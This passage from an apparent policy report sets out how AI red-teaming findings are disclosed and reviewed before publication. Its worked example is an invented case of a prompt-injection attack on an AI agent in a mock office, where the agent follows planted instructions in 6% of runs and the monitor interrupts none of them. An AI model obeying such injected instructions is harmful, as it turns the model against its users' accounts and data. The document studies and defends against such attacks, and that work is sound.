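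Gold Eagle may also be very busy. In October, an official at CISA, which helps manage the scheme, said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). He added that most flaws can safely be ignored and that he needs to see proof before telling anyone to act. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

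CERT is the better choice. It is a group at the same university and coordinates flaw reports among several suppliers. Longpre and colleagues list it as accepting reports about any company's system, and it has begun to handle AI flaws. It will probably want proof too, so the team should be ready to demonstrate the attack privately.

### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US agencies that know of a software flaw weigh telling the supplier, which protects everyone who uses the software, against keeping the flaw secret to use in spying or attacks.

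Few figures on the outcomes are public. According to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were cases from earlier years that had been reconsidered, so agencies had presumably withheld them at first.

The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the agencies kept. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the numbers of flaws submitted for review and excluded from it go into a classified report, and that loopholes let the government withhold some flaws from review. The 39 disclosures could therefore be 10% or 90% of the flaws that agencies considered.

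The law also requires the appendix to include the number of disclosed flaws known to have a patch, according to the text on congress.wiki. The ODNI appendix states that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information, so nobody can judge from the report how much protection the disclosures brought.

It is unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models. MITRE's catalogue supports treating prompt injection like other security weaknesses, so an agency could apply the process to it. But the Senate's pending intelligence bill has a section on AI flaws, which suggests that its sponsors do not think the present rules settle the question. AI is also finding a growing number of flaws, which strains the process, and *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change in response.

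Weighing disclosure against secrecy is also harder when the flaw is in an AI system. Disclosure normally protects the public because a patch follows. If no complete fix exists, an agency can argue that disclosure would achieve little and that it may as well keep the flaw to itself. There are still good reasons to disclose, because customers can limit what an AI agent may do, and a foreign intelligence service could find the same attack wording with a few weeks' work.

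If a security agency hosts the invented project, the contract should require the team to send every finding to the model owner by a fixed date, whether or not the agency decides to use it.

### Limits on publication review

Someone has to read the paper before it is published, because the team may not notice that a screenshot shows part of the agent's standing instructions. But a reviewer with unlimited power could suppress an embarrassing result. AGORA's copy of Section 505 allows restrictions only on classified or proprietary information, and a contract can add four further limits.

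A reviewer who objects to a passage marks it and states in writing the harm that publishing it would cause. The contract allows only three grounds for objection: the passage would help someone attack a system that has not been repaired, it reveals an item on the agreed list of secrets, or it contains classified or personal information. Damage to the company's reputation is not a ground. Each objection expires on a set date, and the passage may then be published unless the reviewer renews the objection with new reasons.

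The model owner and the host's assessment panel review the draft at the same time, within 15 working days. If they miss this deadline, the team may publish. The review normally adds no delay because it takes place during the 90 days.

**An independent appeal.** The second panel also hears these appeals, with the same limit of ten working days, and the company may appeal too. Neither the company nor the host makes the final decision. This also helps the university, which could lose its exemption from the export rules if the company could veto publication.

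The host keeps a public record of each project. Before the first run, it publishes the project's title, the university, the dates, the number of planned runs and the kind of weakness the team will look for. It can leave out the company's name until the product is on sale. After the runs, the host adds whether a paper appeared and whether reviewers removed anything, and on what grounds. For a classified project, the record may have to be limited to a number, a date and the reason for secrecy.

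The record matters because missing studies distort what outsiders believe. Suppose a host runs ten projects, four find a serious weakness, and the owners block three of those four papers. Without the record, readers see seven papers, one of which reports a serious weakness, and conclude that about 14% of agents have one, when the true figure is 40%. With the record, they know that three results are missing and that the true share is between 10% and 40%.

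### How much openness helps attackers

Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect foreign adversaries to find the same flaws anyway, and they add that keeping a system secure by hiding how it works has long been discredited. They also complain that companies do not publish evaluations that others can repeat, so neither the government nor independent researchers can check the companies' safety claims. The same problem arises with a sandbox that publishes only its conclusions.

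Google's figures give them some support. Researchers had seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the software flaws disclosed in 2026.

But this average includes many flaws that criminals would not bother to exploit. Half of the flaws that Google classed as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers say this largely reflects where people use such tools. Attackers had exploited 141 flaws by the end of August, more than in all of 2025, and Google suggests that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. A reliable way to hijack agents from several companies would be one of the rare findings that attackers want.

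Withholding an attack also prevents other researchers from checking it, and a company could then claim that the team had made a mistake. To get an independent check while keeping the attack program on site, the host can admit another research group and let it run the program on the host's machines, under the same conditions as the original team.

Klyman and colleagues are right to support publishing the existence of a weakness, its frequency and the general method, because defenders can act on this information and attackers gain little from it. Their argument is weak for a program that produces working attacks. An adversary might eventually write one, but publication would make it available to every other criminal on the same day.

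### The weakest necessary evidence

The paper can also do harm by claiming too much. If it reports that the agent resisted 94% of attacks, the company may advertise the agent as safe. Singh and colleagues limit such claims with a rule that they write as

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D).

For a claim D, Rel(D) is the set of kinds of evidence the claim requires, chosen from a list of fifteen that includes containment, reproducibility, and how well results carry over to the real world. Each kind d gets a grade e(d) of Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and public evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. The claim's overall grade, L(D), is the lowest of these grades, so excellent evidence of one kind does not make up for missing evidence of another.

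Suppose the team tries its best wording in 400 fresh runs on the version the company plans to sell. The agent obeys in 24 of them, or 6%, and the monitor interrupts none. If the runs are independent, the true rate in the mock office is probably between 4% and 9%. The runs have to be fresh because the team chose this wording for doing well in earlier runs, and some of that success may have been luck.

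The grades below are judgements for this invented case.

| Claim in the draft | Weakest necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed the instruction in 24 of 400 runs in the mock office | Complete records, with matching logs at the company and the facility | Strong |
| Another team would measure about the same rate | The tested version exists only on the company's servers, and nobody has repeated the test | Moderate |
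| A stranger's web page would hijack the agent in 6% of visits | Nobody has compared the mock office with the real web | Weak |
| Customers can safely connect the agent to their real accounts | Nobody has tested whether permission limits hold on real accounts | Absent |

The team can print the first claim as it stands. It can print the second if it adds that the company has agreed to keep the tested version for a year. It should replace the third with a statement that the real rate may be higher or lower, and delete the fourth. Another 10,000 runs in the same mock office would narrow the range of 4% to 9%, but the third claim would still be rated Weak. To improve that rating, the team would have to compare the mock office with real web pages and mailboxes, which would require a new application.

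The rule restricts claims of safety more than warnings. A few recorded attacks that succeeded are enough to prove that someone can hijack this agent in the mock office, but a claim that it is safe needs good evidence of every necessary kind. The contract should therefore forbid the company from quoting the results in advertising unless it includes the limits the team attached to them.

The grades depend on judgement, and a team that wants a stronger claim could leave an awkward kind of evidence out of Rel(D). Singh and colleagues forbid this, but a host has to enforce the rule. The panel's outside specialist, rather than the team, should choose the necessary evidence and assign the grades. Even Strong grades throughout would not prove a claim, because Singh and colleagues treat the lowest grade as an upper limit, not as the probability that the system is safe.

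### What the invented team releases

The same wording also hijacks the model with published weights, so the team must notify two owners. Day 0 is the day the team confirms the result.

| When | Recipient | What the team sends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company | 30 working instructions, the logs of the runs in which they succeeded, and the model versions |
| Day 0 | Developer of the model with published weights | The instructions that worked on that model |
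| Within a week | CERT and companies with similar agents | A description without working examples |
| Day 90 | The public | The paper |

The paper reports that the weakness exists and that the attack also worked on a second model, and it gives the rates for both versions of the agent and for the published attacks. It describes the kind of instruction that succeeded and suggests that customers should require a person's approval before an agent sends mail or deletes files. It includes 20 cleaned transcripts from runs in which the agent resisted, and notes that the team tested only saved web pages and text files.

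The team withholds the working attack instructions, the full logs and the program that writes new attacks. It may publish the instructions that work only on the company's agent once the repair has passed its test. Those that also work on the second model stay at the facility because unrepaired copies of that model will remain in use, and the panel reviews this decision each year. The program also stays at the facility, and other admitted researchers can use it on the machines there. The team returns the agent's standing instructions to the company.

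On the fourteenth working day of the review, the company objects to two passages. One quotes a sentence from the standing instructions, which are on the list of secrets, and the team deletes it. The other gives the 6% failure rate, which the company calls proprietary. Failure rates are not proprietary under the contract, and the second panel rejects the company's appeal eight working days later, so the rate stays in the paper.
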